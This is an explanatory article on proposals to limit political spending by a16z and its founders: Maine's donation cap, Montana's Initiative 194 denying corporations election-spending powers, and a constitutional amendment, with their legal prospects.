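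The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has argued against the cap in both courts. One of its lawyers, Andrew G. Woodson, appears to be the FEC nominee.

The free-speech objection is that people have a right to pool their money. A billionaire can pay for a national ad campaign alone, but most people can only do so as part of a group. Charles Miller of the Institute for Free Speech, which represents the challengers, told The Maine Wire (2025) that Maine "cannot silence independent voices while giving party bosses unlimited fundraising power."

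This is a weak defense of a $25 million gift, since 1,000 people giving $5,000 each could still raise $5 million. It is stronger for new groups that depend on a few early backers. A cap like Maine's would also have stopped the large transfers from a nonprofit that Public First's campaign for Bores relied on. Limits written by members of Congress could protect incumbents too, because challengers usually need more advertising to become known.

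Donors could also get around a cap. Andreessen and Horowitz could buy ads themselves, which would at least show their names on screen, or they could give to dark money nonprofits. Tax law limits how much of a nonprofit's work can be electoral, but a large one can still spend millions on elections. A cap without stronger disclosure could therefore turn much of the known $115.5 million into dark money, and the public would know less about the firm's politics than it does now.

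### Montana's attempt to redefine the corporation

Montana took a different approach on November 3, 2026. About 65% of voters approved Initiative 194 in a state Trump had won by nearly 20 points, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Montana Tests a Novel Way Around Citizens United* (2026). Under the initiative, "artificial persons," including corporations, partnerships and nonprofits, have no power to spend money on elections. An organization that breaks the rule loses its right to do business in Montana, according to the ballot text published with Bolton's *Dark money ballot initiative receives Montanans’ support* (2026).

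The theory is that corporations have only the powers that states give them, so a state that never grants them the power to spend on politics is not restricting anyone's speech, and it can deny that power to companies from other states too. The initiative's sponsors, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025), cite an 1869 Supreme Court case in support. They add that the plan would end dark money in Montana, because the nonprofits that channel it are also corporations. If so, the plan would address the concern about displacement, which Maine's cap does not.

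But the majority in Citizens United had already rejected the idea that a state can make companies give up political speech in exchange for the advantages of incorporation. The Supreme Court struck down an old Montana ban in 2012, and a new one that the state's voters approved that year lasted only until 2013, according to Ballotpedia.

The Montana Supreme Court unanimously dismissed a challenge to the new initiative before the vote, News From The States reported. The court did so because it prefers not to review initiatives in advance, and it did not rule on whether this one is constitutional. The state Republican committee and others have since sued, saying that the measure violates free speech and uses vague terms, according to TriplePundit's *Montana, Michigan and More U.S. States Vote to Kick Big Money Out* (2026).

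For a16z, a national version of the initiative would mostly change the named donor. The firm itself seems to have supplied most of the $97.5 million for Fairshake and Leading the Future, but the initiative exempts individuals and political committees, so Andreessen and Horowitz could have given the same amount personally. Companies with many shareholders, such as Coinbase, would find it harder to replace their donations.

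Maine has tried a narrower corporate ban, aimed at companies that foreign governments partly own or influence. A federal court has permanently blocked important parts of it, according to *Free Speech For People’s Statement on the Federal District Court of Maine’s* (Erikson, 2026).

### Amending the Constitution

A constitutional amendment could remove the Supreme Court's objections, but whether it affected a16z's founders would depend on its wording. Andreessen and Horowitz could still donate as individuals if the amendment only denied corporations the free-speech rights of people. An amendment that let Congress limit anyone's political spending could cover them too, though Congress would still have to pass the limits. Critics of that broader version fear giving politicians power over how much people may spend to criticize them.

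*The New Political Kingmakers*, by Move to Amend, a group campaigning for a constitutional amendment, presents AI, crypto and gambling money as a problem for both parties. Any amendment would need support from both, because it takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and Democrats are projected to have about 258 and 56. Then 38 state legislatures would have to ratify it, so 13 could stop it. The Montana vote suggests that many Republican voters would support limits on corporate money, but the state party's lawsuit suggests Republican officials would be much harder to persuade.
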